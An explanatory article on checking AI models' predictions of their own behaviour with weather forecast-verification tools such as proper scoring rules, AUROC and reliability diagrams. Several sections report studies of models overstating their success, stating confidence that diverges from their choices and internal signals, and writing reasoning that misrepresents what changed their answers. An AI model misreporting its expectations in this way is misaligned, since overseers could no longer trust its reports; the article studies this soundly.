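# Checking AI models' predictions of their own behaviour with forecast-verification methods

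## What a model's self-forecast is and how it can be checked

A self-forecast is a prediction that an AI model makes about its own behaviour before anyone knows the outcome. For example, a model might predict how likely it is to finish a task, or how often it will give way when a user argues with it. AI researchers have only recently begun to check such predictions, but meteorologists have long issued probabilities of rain and compared them with whether it rained, a practice they call forecast verification. Their methods apply to almost any forecast that someone can later compare with an observation, including self-forecasts.

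A coding agent is a language model with tools for reading files, editing them and running commands. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a software engineer who wants one to fix an error in a login service and asks how likely it is to succeed. The estimate is 72% before any code is written, 78% while the work is under way, and 92% once the patch (the proposed change to the code) is complete. Another agent, told to look for bugs, estimates 85%, but the patch fails.

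This one failure shows very little about whether the forecasts were good, because a forecast of 72% allows a 28% chance of failure, and events with that probability are common. Over many tasks, though, these agents did turn out to be overconfident. Judging a forecast requires specifying exactly what it was about and collecting enough others like it. It also requires deciding what "good" means, which weather forecasters themselves have disagreed about.

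### Who forecasts what, and when

Kaddour and colleagues write the quantity that their agents estimate as

*P*(agent on model *M* succeeds at task *t* | *I*),

the probability of success given *I*, the information available when the question comes. A change to any of these letters gives a different forecast.

A forecast counts as a self-forecast if the forecaster and the actor share the same underlying model, *M*. This is a looser sense of "self" than a person's. In the example, one agent gave the 72% and another wrote the patch, but both ran on *M*, with different prompts and permissions. The version of *M* also matters. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) trained models on records of their own behaviour and found that the training also changed the behaviour, so a trained model was partly describing the model as it had been before training.

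Success at *t* needs a more careful definition when the task has many steps. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), an agent states its confidence alongside every action. This confidence is meant to estimate *P*(*Y* = 1 | *h*), where *Y* is 1 if the agent eventually solves the task and 0 if it does not, and *h* is the history so far, including the prompt, the earlier actions and the feedback from the environment. One could instead ask for the chance that the current step is correct, but a long task usually has many workable routes, so there may be no single right next step.

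A self-forecast has to be made before the model works out its answer. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models for their chance of success on each of 1,140 short Python tasks and, in a separate prompt, had them attempt the task. For these tasks, the study used only models that do not reason at length before answering, or reasoning models with that ability switched off. A reasoning model could work out the entire solution in its hidden reasoning before stating its chance of success. Its estimate might then be very accurate, but it would be an assessment of a finished answer rather than a forecast.

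A model can also forecast things about itself other than success. It can forecast its conduct, such as whether it will refuse a request or drop a correct answer when the user pushes back. It can also forecast a feature of its output. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, showed the model Opus 4.7 a small programming problem and asked for the probability that its code would call at least one function from a list of built-ins. The model answered 0.92, on the grounds that one of those functions was the idiomatic choice, but only one of the five programs it wrote used any of them.

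A model can also forecast the effect of a changed prompt. The models in *Introspective Coupling* (2026), for instance, are trained to predict whether a user's hint will change their answer to a multiple-choice question. Even strong models can get such forecasts wrong. Zeng and colleagues added a short misleading statement to a school mathematics problem that GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had both solved correctly. The answer changed from 623 to 622 in nine of ten trials for GPT-5.5 and in all ten for Gemini. When the researchers asked each model separately whether the edit would change its answer, both answered no.

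Some self-forecasts concern a single event, such as whether the model will refuse a request, and others concern a rate, such as how often it will refuse that request. Checking a rate requires repeated trials, which researchers run in different ways. Zeng and colleagues run the same prompt several times, which measures the randomness in the model's output. Blandfort and Pawar pool different questions. For each subject in a broad multiple-choice exam, a model forecasts the share of its correct answers that it will abandon under pushback. That rate reflects both the randomness and real differences between questions.

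Rates estimated from a handful of trials are rough. If a feature truly appears half the time, the chance that five samples will show it at most once is nearly one in five. But even a rough rate can show that a forecast is badly wrong. If the true rate in the programming example had been 0.92, the chance of seeing the feature at most once in five samples would have been only about one in 5,000.

A self-forecast is a prediction that the model states. Researchers can also predict a model's behaviour from its internals, without asking it anything. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers ask models how confident they are and also train linear probes on the models' hidden states, the lists of numbers that the network computes as it processes a prompt. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability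 that the answer is correct. The researchers fit the weights to past outcomes. A probe that predicts well shows that the network contains information about the outcome, but not that the model can put that information into words.

An accurate self-forecast also does not show that the model used information about its own internals. The forecast might be based on cues in the prompt or on general knowledge of how language models behave. Zeng and colleagues deliberately count it as a success in either case.

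### Forecasts and outcomes in pairs

Checking a model's self-forecasts requires pairs, each consisting of a forecast and the outcome that followed. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) collects such pairs for refusals. Gondil assembled 300 requests on ten sensitive topics, from clearly safe to clearly harmful, along with paraphrases of each. The model first sees a request and predicts whether it will refuse, with a confidence from 1 to 5. It then receives the same request in a fresh context and responds, and a classifier labels the response as refusal or compliance. Because the model can't see its prediction when it responds, the prediction can't influence the response. In everyday use, however, a model often does have earlier conversation in its context.

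When a model makes a yes-or-no forecast of a yes-or-no event, each pair of forecast and outcome falls into one of four categories. *Forecast verification*, an online guide maintained by meteorologists, gives their standard names. If the event is refusal, a hit is a refusal that the model predicted, and a miss is a refusal that it did not predict. A false alarm is a predicted refusal that did not happen, and a correct negative is compliance that the model predicted.

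A model's measured accuracy at predicting its own behaviour can depend a good deal on how its responses are classified. Models often refuse one part of a request and help with another. Gondil counts these partial refusals as refusals, and by that definition GPT-5.2 predicts its own behaviour correctly 88.9% of the time, against 80.0% for Llama 3.1 405B. If only full refusals count, GPT-5.2 drops to 56.8%, below Llama's 79.7%, even though the models' predictions are the same in both cases.

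Zeng and colleagues face a similar choice when they decide whether an edit has changed a model's answer. They compare the most common answer before and after the edit. In one coding example, two of five programs used an explicit loop before the edit and all five did afterwards. This counts as a change because the majority switched. If three of the five had used a loop before the edit, the result would not have counted as a change.

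Outcomes are measurements, and measurements contain errors. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) uses a second language model to judge whether a response is a refusal, and that model can be wrong. Rain gauges have errors too. According to *Forecast verification*, weather forecasters mostly ignore errors in their observations, which does little harm when those errors are much smaller than the errors in the forecasts.

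The joint distribution of forecasts and outcomes shows how often each forecast occurs with each outcome. Brooks and Doswell (1996), in *A Comparison of Measures-Oriented and Distributions-Oriented Approaches to Forecast Verification*, point out that, timing aside, it contains all the information relevant to judging how well forecasts match outcomes. But it is large: a model that can state any whole percentage from 0 to 100 about a yes-or-no event has 202 possible combinations of forecast and outcome, too many for an experiment with 100 tasks to cover. Researchers therefore group similar forecasts or reduce the pairs to a few summary numbers, and either approach loses some information.

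### Murphy's three kinds of goodness

The forecasts in such a list can be judged on the three kinds of goodness that the meteorologist Allan Murphy distinguished in *What is a good forecast?* (1993): consistency, quality and value. *Extreme Weather Bench* (2026) still uses his terms to judge weather forecasts that AI systems produce.

A forecast is consistent when it matches what the forecaster actually expects. A forecaster who thinks rain is 50% likely but announces 90% is inconsistent, whether or not it rains. Brooks and Doswell note that consistency is the only kind of forecast goodness wholly within the forecaster's control. It is hard for other people to check because, as *Forecasting Electricity Prices* (2022) explains, following Murphy, the forecaster's judgment exists only in the forecaster's mind.

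Before starting a set of coding tasks, Gemini 3 Pro put its chance of success at 99% on average, but it solved 22% of them. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that this gap reflects a reluctance to express uncertainty as well as error. If they are right, the forecasts were badly inconsistent with the model's own expectations. Brown, in *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*, quotes Murphy's description of ignoring uncertainty as "an extreme form of inconsistency". But a model that expected to succeed at every task would have given the same forecasts, so the forecasts and outcomes alone are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

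Quality is agreement between forecasts and outcomes, so it can be measured from pairs of the two. In Gondil's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5's predictions matched its behaviour 95.7% of the time. This figure measures quality regardless of what the model privately expected, but it averages over easy and hard cases. On requests that the model sometimes refused and sometimes answered, depending on the wording, its predictions matched its behaviour between 77% and 79% of the time. *Forecast verification* warns that pooling different kinds of cases can hide where forecasts are weak.

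Value is the benefit someone gets from using the forecasts to make a decision. Suppose a company wants a person to review every request where the model is unsure how it will behave. Sonnet 4.5 gave its top confidence rating to 85.4% of its predictions, and 98.3% of those were correct. In 1,000 requests, we would expect about 43 wrong predictions, about 28 of them among the 146 requests that the person reviews. The reviewer would therefore see about two thirds of the wrong predictions by reading about a seventh of the requests. The same rule would help little with Llama 3.1 405B, which was right only 76.3% of the time when it was most confident. Even with Sonnet 4.5, whether the review is worthwhile depends on the cost of a mistake and the cost of the reviewer's time, neither of which Gondil measured.

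High quality does not guarantee high value in a forecast, though many people assume it does, as *Extreme Weather Bench* observes, and value gets less study as a result. *Forecast verification* gives the example of a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is nearly always right and helps almost nobody. A model's forecast that it has a 99% chance of adding two small numbers correctly is much the same. A forecast can also score poorly and still be valuable. One that predicts scattered thunderstorms but puts each storm in slightly the wrong place will do badly on most standard measures, yet it may still be very useful to the person who has to warn the public.

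### One hundred tasks

To see how the summary numbers work, suppose a model forecasts its chance of success on each of 100 tasks before attempting any of them. It gives itself a 90% chance on 60 tasks and succeeds on 36 of them. It gives itself a 50% chance on the other 40 and succeeds on 8.

| Forecast | Tasks | Successes | Failures | Share that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 36 | 24 | 60% |
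| 50% | 40 | 8 | 32 | 20% |
| All tasks | 100 | 44 | 56 | 44% |

The base rate is the share of cases in which the event occurs. The model succeeds at 36 + 8 = 44 tasks out of 100, so the base rate is 44%. Someone who knew only this about the tasks could do no better than forecast 44% for each one.

The mean forecast is the average of the stated probabilities, (60 × 0.9 + 40 × 0.5) / 100 = 0.74. Overconfidence is the mean forecast minus the actual success rate, 0.74 − 0.44 = 0.30, or 30 percentage points. Gaps of this size are common. *Blind Spots* (2026) had models forecast their success at command-line tasks and found overconfidence ranging from 13 points for GLM-5.2 to 41 points for Qwen3.5-9B.

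Because overconfidence is a difference between averages, errors in opposite directions cancel. In Brooks and Doswell's temperature example, a forecaster who is 20 degrees too warm on five days and 20 degrees too cold on five others has the same mean error as one who is exactly right on all ten. Similarly, a model that overstates its chances on half of its tasks and understates them equally on the other half would have an overconfidence of zero.

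Overconfidence also doesn't show whether the model gave higher forecasts to the tasks it went on to solve. Researchers often measure this with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. A score of 1 means that every success received a higher forecast than every failure, and 0.5 is the score expected from random guessing.

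The example has 44 successes and 56 failures, so there are 44 × 56 = 2,464 possible pairs of one success and one failure. In 36 × 32 = 1,152 pairs, the success has the higher forecast because it comes from the 90% group and the failure comes from the 50% group. In 36 × 24 + 8 × 32 = 1,120 pairs, both tasks come from the same group, so their forecasts tie. In the remaining 8 × 24 = 192 pairs, the failure has the higher forecast. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (1,152 + 560) / 2,464, or about 0.69. For comparison, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) used probes on the internals of Gemma 3 27B, just before it answered a question, to predict whether the answer would be correct. The best probe reached 0.59.

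The AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts. If the model had forecast 60% and 20% instead of 90% and 50%, it would not have been overconfident, but its AUROC would still have been 0.69. Its Brier score, the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome, would have improved. A model that forecast 44% every time would not have been overconfident either, but all 2,464 pairs would have been ties. Its AUROC would have been 0.5, and its forecasts would not have helped an engineer decide which tasks to hand over.

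## Whether the model reports what it expects

Gemini 3 Pro forecast 99% success on its coding tasks but solved 22%. Outcomes alone cannot show whether it misjudged its chances or misreported them. If its expectations were mistaken, it needs better information about itself to improve its forecasts. If it misreported sound expectations, asking a different question may be enough. Murphy showed by example that inconsistency between expectations and forecasts also directly changes the other kinds of goodness, quality and value.

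### Scoring rules that favour honesty

One way to encourage consistency is to use a scoring rule, such as the Brier score, that gives forecasters their best expected score when they report the probability they believe. The Brier score for a single forecast is (*c* − *x*)², where *c* is the reported probability and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The score for a set of forecasts is the average. A perfect set scores 0, and a forecaster who always reports 50% scores 0.25.

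Suppose a forecaster believes that the event has probability *p* but reports *c*. By the forecaster's own lights, there is a chance *p* of losing (1 − *c*)² and a chance 1 − *p* of losing *c*². The expected loss is therefore

*p*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *p*)*c*² = (*c* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

If a model believes an event has probability *p* and reports *c*, its expected loss is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*c* − *p*)². The first term reflects how uncertain the event is, and the report does not affect it. The second term is zero only when the report equals the belief. With a belief of 0.7, the expected loss is 0.21 for an honest report, 0.25 for a report of 0.9, and 0.30 for a report of 1.

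A scoring rule is proper if honest reporting gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if every other report gives a worse one. The Brier score is strictly proper, but some natural alternatives are not even proper, such as the absolute error, which is the distance between the report *c* and the outcome *x*. For a forecaster with belief *p*, the expected absolute error is *p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)*c*. If *p* is 0.7, this equals 0.7 − 0.4*c*, which falls as *c* rises, so the honest report of 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.42 while a report of 1 has an expected loss of only 0.30. Under this rule, a forecaster does best by reporting 1 for any belief above 0.5 and 0 for any belief below it. Wilson (2008), in *Another look at proper scoring rules for probability forecasts*, contrasts linear scores of this type with proper ones such as the Brier score.

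The choice of rule matters even when no forecaster is trying to game it. For the 100 tasks in the earlier example, where the model forecast 90% on 60 and 50% on the other 40, two other sets of forecasts would have compared as follows:

| Forecasts for the two groups | Brier score | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 50% (the model's own) | 0.298 | 0.452 |
| 60% and 20% (the observed rates) | 0.208 | 0.416 |
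| 100% and 0% | 0.320 | 0.320 |

The absolute error gives a better score to forecasts of total certainty, which were wrong on 32 tasks, than to forecasts that match the observed rates exactly. Bröcker and Smith (2006), in *Scoring Probabilistic Forecasts*, argue for proper scores because of this kind of contradiction, in which an improper score can rank one forecast above another even if the outcomes follow the second forecast's probabilities. Their argument does not depend on the forecaster's motives, and anyone can check whether a score is proper before collecting data.

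Motives matter if the aim is honest reporting. A forecaster who privately expected a 22% success rate but announced 99% would have an expected Brier loss of 0.76 per task, against 0.17 for an honest report. But that penalty can encourage a model to be honest only if the score shapes its training, or if the model knows about the score and considers it when choosing what to report.

Training on a Brier reward also does not settle whether a model reports what it expects. The reward depends only on the stated probability and the outcome, so it pushes the model's stated probabilities towards the observed frequencies whatever the model expects. This directly improves the quality of the forecasts but may leave their consistency with the model's expectations unchanged.

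To check consistency, researchers have compared what a model says with its choices when something is at stake, its answers to the same question in other words, and signals in its internal activations. Much of this work concerns confidence in answers already given, so it bears only indirectly on forecasts made before an attempt.

### Choices under stakes

If someone claims to be 90% sure of something and then turns down an even bet on it, we start to doubt that they are that sure. Researchers can offer models similar bets.

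*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* tested whether models' decisions matched their forecasts of their own success. The researchers offered each model a series of nine contracts for programming tasks. A success earned $1, a failure cost $1, and declining cost nothing, so a model maximising expected profit should accept whenever its chance of success was above 50%. For each contract, the model stated its chance of success and decided whether to accept. The stated probabilities strongly predicted the decisions, which were roughly what an expected-utility maximiser with those probabilities would have chosen. The researchers take this as evidence that models report their confidence reliably.

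The models' decisions give some support to the view that they report what they expect, but the researchers also used those decisions to estimate the models' attitudes to risk. After a few contracts, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of them, although its average forecast had fallen only slightly and was still well above 50%. The researchers infer that the model was averse to risk, but its real expectations might instead have fallen further than its stated ones. Because the stakes were fixed at a dollar each way, the decisions fit either explanation.

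Varying the penalty for wrong answers ought to help test whether a model reports what it expects, and *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) did this. Models scored 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for abstaining, and lost *λ* points for a wrong answer. If a model's confidence is *c*, its expected score from answering is *c* − (1 − *c*)*λ*, so it should answer only if *c* is at least *λ*/(1 + *λ*). That threshold is 50% when *λ* is 1, 91% when *λ* is 10, and 99% when *λ* is 100.

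The models' stated confidence and rate of abstaining changed little as the penalty rose from 0.1 to 100. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2 stated an average confidence of 76% when the penalty was 10 or more. Only 12% of its decisions to answer or abstain matched what its stated confidence called for. Explicitly instructing the models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference across the models tested.

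Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model's decisions might match what it really expects better than they match what it says it expects. If so, a model that keeps answering at a penalty of 100 would have to be at least 99% sure of nearly every answer. It seems more likely that these models did not take the penalty into account, in which case their choices are a poor guide to what they expected.

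The two results can be reconciled because the contract experiment compared tasks at fixed stakes, whereas Wang and colleagues changed the stakes. A model can be more willing to act on tasks where it states higher confidence, yet fail to require more confidence when mistakes carry a larger penalty.

A model's stated confidence may predict its choices better than it predicts whether its answers are correct. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer questions and rate their confidence. Each model learned only afterwards that it could either show its answer to a user or replace it with "I don't know". Kumaran then used AUROC to measure how well the ratings predicted this choice and how well they predicted correctness. In each of eight combinations of model and question set, confidence ratings on a labelled scale predicted the choice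 better than correctness, with an AUROC 0.05 to 0.26 higher.

Kumaran compared the stated confidence with the probability that the network assigned to its chosen option as it answered. This probability predicted the choice and correctness about equally well, with a median difference of 0.02. After Kumaran removed what the stated confidence shared with this probability, the remainder still predicted the choice but barely predicted correctness.

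Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mostly expresses a model's readiness to stand behind an answer. If so, these models are consistent in one sense, because their words match a state that also guides their behaviour. But a user who asks for the chance that an answer is correct, and takes "90%" to be that chance, would be misreading what is mostly a report of the model's readiness.

### The same question in different words

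A settled expectation should also stay the same when the question is reworded. Someone who thinks an answer is 90% likely to be right should sound confident whether they are asked for a percentage, asked to pick a label, or offered a bet.

Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested this on five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They used three sets of factual questions, including obscure items from the trivia collection PopQA, and three sets of mathematics problems, ranging from school arithmetic to competition level. Each model received 500 questions from each set, for a total of 15,000 across the five models. The researchers set their hypotheses and pass marks before running the study.

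The researchers asked about confidence in three formats. The first was a whole number from 0 to 100. The second was a choice of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", which they converted to fixed probabilities. The third was a choice between answering and passing, with 1 point for a correct answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass. If *p* is the probability the model assigns to being right, answering has an expected score of *p* − 2(1 − *p*), which is better than passing only when *p* is above two-thirds.

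The researchers compared the formats by rank correlation, which is 1 if two formats put the questions in the same order and around 0 if the orders are unrelated. They had required at least 0.60 for every pair.

| Formats compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Number and label | 0.13 |
| Number and answer-or-pass choice | −0.07 |
| Label and answer-or-pass choice | 0.25 |

Part of this failure comes from how little the model's numbers vary. The model stated 90 or higher in 13,121 of the 15,000 cases, which leaves little variation for any other format to match. But that can't explain the weak match between labels and choices, because that comparison doesn't use the numbers.

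The models' choices also contradict their ratings in a way that doesn't depend on ranking. The models passed on 26.8% of the answers rated at 90 or higher, or about 3,500 answers. With a 90% chance of being right, a model would gain 0.7 points on average by answering and nothing by passing. Caution could explain a pass at that level only if the model weighted a lost point at least 4.5 times as heavily as a gained one. A simpler explanation is that many of the high ratings did not reflect expectations on which the models would act.

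These are small models from a single family, and larger ones may be steadier. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, compared nine models and found that the smaller ones were more sensitive to slight changes in a prompt. Still, the result is a reason for caution about using a single wording. If a model's percentage and its choice disagree, at least one of them does not reflect what the model expects, and we can't tell which from the disagreement alone.

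### Signals inside the network

Researchers with access to a model's activations can look there for an expectation without relying on the model's words or choices. They first need some evidence that one exists, because the model might have no expectation about its answer until someone asks, and then make up a number.

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, found evidence, mainly in Gemma 3 27B, that a model's confidence rating depends partly on information it computed before the rating was requested. Their prompt contained a question, the model's answer, a line break and then a request for a confidence rating. These models process text from left to right, so their activations at the line break cannot depend on the request that follows. When the researchers altered those activations, the later rating changed.

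In the most informative version of the experiment, the researchers copied the activations at the line break from a low-confidence case into a high-confidence one. The stated confidence fell, although the question and answer had not changed. Copying activations between two high-confidence cases had no such effect. So the rating depends at least partly on an assessment that the network made before anyone asked for it. Information probably reaches the rating by other routes too, because when the researchers scrambled the answer and then restored the activations at the line break, only part of the original confidence returned.

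In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model's activations contain better estimates than the ones it states. They mainly studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained to predict news events from retrieved articles. They trained probes on its activations to predict whether its answer would be right, and compared the best probe with the model's stated probability.

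The probe's estimates matched observed frequencies more closely than the model's stated probabilities did. The average gap between confidence and accuracy, measured over groups of similar forecasts, was 4.4 percentage points for the probe and 9.3 for the stated probabilities. When the model stated about 93%, it was right 70% of the time. But the probe was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.756 compared with 0.758 for the stated probabilities.

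That combination is weak evidence that the model's internal states hold more information about its chances of success than its stated probabilities do. The researchers fitted the probe to past outcomes, so it could learn how often each internal state goes with success, but the stated probabilities had no such correction. Replacing each stated number with the success rate that usually follows it might have closed much of the gap. There is a hint of this in the same study, where one model's stated confidence on mathematics problems, after a correction of this kind, matched observed frequencies slightly better than the probe did.

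The evidence from two other models is better. On forecasting questions, probes of GLM-4.7-Flash's activations reached an AUROC of 0.768, compared with 0.669 for its stated confidence. For GLM-4.5-Air, the figures were 0.783 and 0.691. Relabelling the stated numbers without changing their order could not produce these improvements, because AUROC depends only on order. When the researchers excluded cases in which the model had already written an answer or a probability in its reasoning, the probe's advantage was still clear for GLM-4.5-Air, at 0.11. For GLM-4.7-Flash it fell to 0.055, which could be due to chance. At least one model's activations therefore contained information about its success that its stated confidence left out.

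A model's written reasoning can be a misleading guide to what it expects. Sarfati and colleagues removed one news article at a time from Eternis-Forecaster's prompts and found 460 cases in which the stated probability moved by more than five percentage points. In 107 of them (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it would have by chance. Even in these cases, the probe's estimate usually moved in the same direction as the stated probability, so the stated probability was a better guide to what had changed than the written reasoning.

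The model's stated confidence also seems to depend little on its reasoning. When the researchers made a larger version of the model answer without any reasoning, its average confidence on each question was almost the same as with reasoning, with a rank correlation of 0.90 on the main test set. On two thirds of the questions, its answer also matched the one it most often gave after reasoning.

Other probes predict what a model will do before it has produced any output, which brings them closer to self-forecasts. Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, trained probes on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B at the last word or symbol of the prompt. The probes predicted behaviour such as whether the model would decline to answer or break a required output format. They also used separate data to set a confidence threshold for each probe, so that it made a prediction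 only where it was likely to be right at least 90% of the time.

For 83% of a collection of harmful and harmless requests, the probe made a prediction about whether the model would refuse or comply, and more than 90% of these predictions were right. For questions that may have no answer, it made predictions on 44% of one dataset and about 15% of another. The NeurIPS version of *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* reports that a warning system built on such probes cut successful jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into unsafe behaviour) by 91%.

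The probes did much worse on other targets. They could predict whether the model would be unsure of its answer in only about 4% of cases, and they were close to random guessing on whether it would answer a multiple-choice question incorrectly. A network's activations may thus contain a lot of information about what the model is about to do but very little about whether it will be right. Probes on Eternis-Forecaster's activations at the end of the prompt did predict correctness, with an AUROC of about 0.76, but they could have done so just by detecting whether the retrieved articles contained the answer. The model was right at least 86% of the time when they did and about 30% of the time when they did not.

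Ashok and May did not ask the model to forecast its own refusals, and a probe can predict behaviour without detecting anything that could be called an expectation. Ghosh and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model would give conflicting answers when asked the same question repeatedly. For 9 of 11 combinations of model and factual question set, the early-layer signal they studied predicted no better than a simple classifier given only the words of the question. In those cases the probe may have been detecting the question's topic or phrasing rather than anything the model had computed about itself.

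### Models without a settled expectation

All of these tests assume that the model has an expectation to report, but it might not have one. The model might have one tendency that produces percentages and another that produces decisions to answer or pass, with no real view underlying either.

Matta and colleagues test whether a model's confidence could come from any single coherent set of probabilities. One of their tests uses two-step questions. For example, to give the birth year of a film's director, a model has to identify the director and then find the year. If the researchers supply the director's name, the question cannot get harder, so a coherent forecaster should be at least as confident as it was before.

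One test measured the confidence of Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking by asking it each question 16 times and counting how often it gave the same answer. In 31% of cases, the model was more confident about the full question than about the easier remainder, which breaks the rule that confidence should not be lower for the easier task. Its stated confidence broke this rule in only 4.9% of cases, but mainly because it was nearly always close to 100%. Another test found these high numbers inconsistent with each other, since the probabilities a model gives to competing answers to one question should add up to 1, and this model's total was off by about 5 on average.

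These results do not prove that the model lacks a settled expectation. Matta and colleagues point out that a violation can arise because the underlying beliefs are incoherent or because the measurement fails to capture them. Treating how often a model repeats an answer as its degree of belief assumes that sampling reflects belief. The activation swaps in Gemma 3 27B count somewhat against the objection, since they changed an internal state that existed before the question about confidence and that influenced the reply. However, that evidence concerns answers the model has already written, and a forecast about a task it has not yet attempted may not draw on any such state.

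If a model has no settled expectation, its forecasts are neither honest nor dishonest, and consistency in Murphy's sense does not apply to them. Much of the evidence is still useful. Evaluators can check the stated numbers against the outcomes, and they can still rank the forecasts with proper scores because Bröcker and Smith's argument does not require the forecaster to believe anything.

If a model's percentages, labels and choices agree, an overseer can treat them as a single forecast without deciding what produces them. If they disagree as badly as they do in the Qwen2.5 models, a good record in one format applies only to that format. An engineer who has checked a model's percentages against a thousand outcomes, and then starts asking it to choose between answering and passing, needs to check the choices separately.

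## Whether stated probabilities match observed frequencies

An engineer can compare a model's stated percentages with recorded outcomes without knowing the model's internal estimates. The forecasts are reliable, or calibrated, if the model succeeds at about 90% of the tasks it rates at 90%, about half of those it rates at 50%, and so on. The engineer can take the percentages at face value only if they are reliable, but reliability is only one part of quality in Murphy's sense, since a model could achieve it by forecasting the base rate for every task.

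### Drawing a reliability diagram

The usual check is a reliability diagram. *Reliability and sharpness diagrams*, a guide from Britain's weather service, the Met Office, explains how to draw one. We sort past forecasts into bins by stated probability (0–10%, 10–20% and so on) and work out how often the event happened in each bin. We then plot one point per bin, with the stated probability on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis.

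If the forecasts are reliable, the points lie on the diagonal, where the stated probability equals the observed frequency. When the event is success, a point below the diagonal means overconfidence and a point above it means underconfidence. In the Met Office's example, unusually warm seasons occur about 55% of the time when the forecast probability is 65%.

The 100 tasks from the earlier example produce two points, one at a stated probability of 90% and a success rate of 60%, the other at 50% and 20%. Both are 30 percentage points below the diagonal, so the model overstated its chances by the same amount whether it was very confident or unsure. The line joining them slopes upwards because the model succeeded more often where its forecasts were higher. Resolution measures that difference in success rates and is separate from reliability.

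A diagram should also show how many forecasts each point is based on, because otherwise a point based on three forecasts looks as reliable as one based on 300. The Met Office adds a second chart showing how often the forecaster issued each probability. For the 100 tasks, this chart would have a bar of 60 at 90% and a bar of 40 at 50%. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* uses a single chart, with each marker's area proportional to the number of forecasts it represents.

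### Expected calibration error

Researchers often reduce the diagram to one number, the expected calibration error (ECE). This is the average vertical distance between the points and the diagonal, with each point weighted by its share of the forecasts:

ECE = Σ (*n*_b / *N*) × |*o*_b − *f*_b|

Here *N* is the total number of forecasts and *n*_b is the number in bin *b*. The mean forecast in that bin is *f*_b, and the observed success rate is *o*_b. For the 100 tasks, the ECE is 0.6 × |0.6 − 0.9| + 0.4 × |0.2 − 0.5| = 0.18 + 0.12 = 0.30.

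The model's overconfidence was also 0.30. The ECE and the overconfidence are equal because both points are below the diagonal. Suppose a model forecasts 90% on 50 tasks and succeeds at 70% of them, then forecasts 30% on another 50 and succeeds at half. Its mean forecast and its success rate are both 60%, so its overconfidence is zero. But each point is 0.20 from the diagonal, one below and one above, so its ECE is 0.20. Because errors in different bins cannot cancel in the ECE, it is never smaller than the size of the overconfidence.

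Errors can still cancel inside a bin. If we put all 100 of those forecasts into a single bin, the mean forecast and success rate are both 60%, and the ECE falls from 0.20 to zero even though the model hasn't changed. An ECE is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the bins, and ECEs from studies that use different bins may not be comparable.

Reliability diagrams also depend on the choice of bins. *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2021) plots one set of daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, using 9, 10 and 11 equal-width bins, and the three diagrams look drastically different. Choosing bins that hold equal numbers of forecasts does not reliably solve the problem, because forecasters often repeat the same value, and a small change can move all the forecasts with that value into the next bin.

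### Noise from small samples

Even perfectly reliable forecasts rarely land exactly on the diagonal, for the same reason that ten tosses of a fair coin often don't give five heads. The typical gap, called the standard error, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) for *n* independent forecasts of probability *p*. The table gives an example for a perfectly reliable model that always forecasts 80%.

| Forecasts in the bin | Standard error (percentage points) | Range of success rates that occurs 97% of the time | Average distance from the diagonal (percentage points) |
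|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.6 | 60% to 100% | 9.7 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 72% to 88% | 3.2 |

With ten forecasts, the model has a 12% chance of succeeding six times or fewer, which would put its point at least 20 percentage points below the diagonal. With 100 forecasts, the chance of a shortfall that large is about four in a million. The last column matters for the ECE because the ECE counts every departure from the diagonal as error. With ten forecasts in the bin, this perfectly calibrated model would have an average ECE of about 0.10.

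In *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams*, Bröcker and Smith (2007) proposed drawing this noise on the diagram as consistency bars. To make them, a computer draws forecasts at random from the real ones. It then simulates an outcome for each as if the forecasts were reliable, so that a forecast of 80% leads to success with probability 80%, and calculates the success rate in each bin. After many repetitions, the range containing, say, the middle 90% of a bin's success rates becomes a vertical bar across the diagonal.

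Reliable forecasts would seldom put a given point outside its bar, although in a diagram with ten bins and 90% bars, even a perfectly reliable forecaster would have about one point outside its bar by chance. A point inside its bar is weaker evidence, because a bin with few forecasts has a long bar, and the point could fall inside it even if the forecasts were considerably overconfident.

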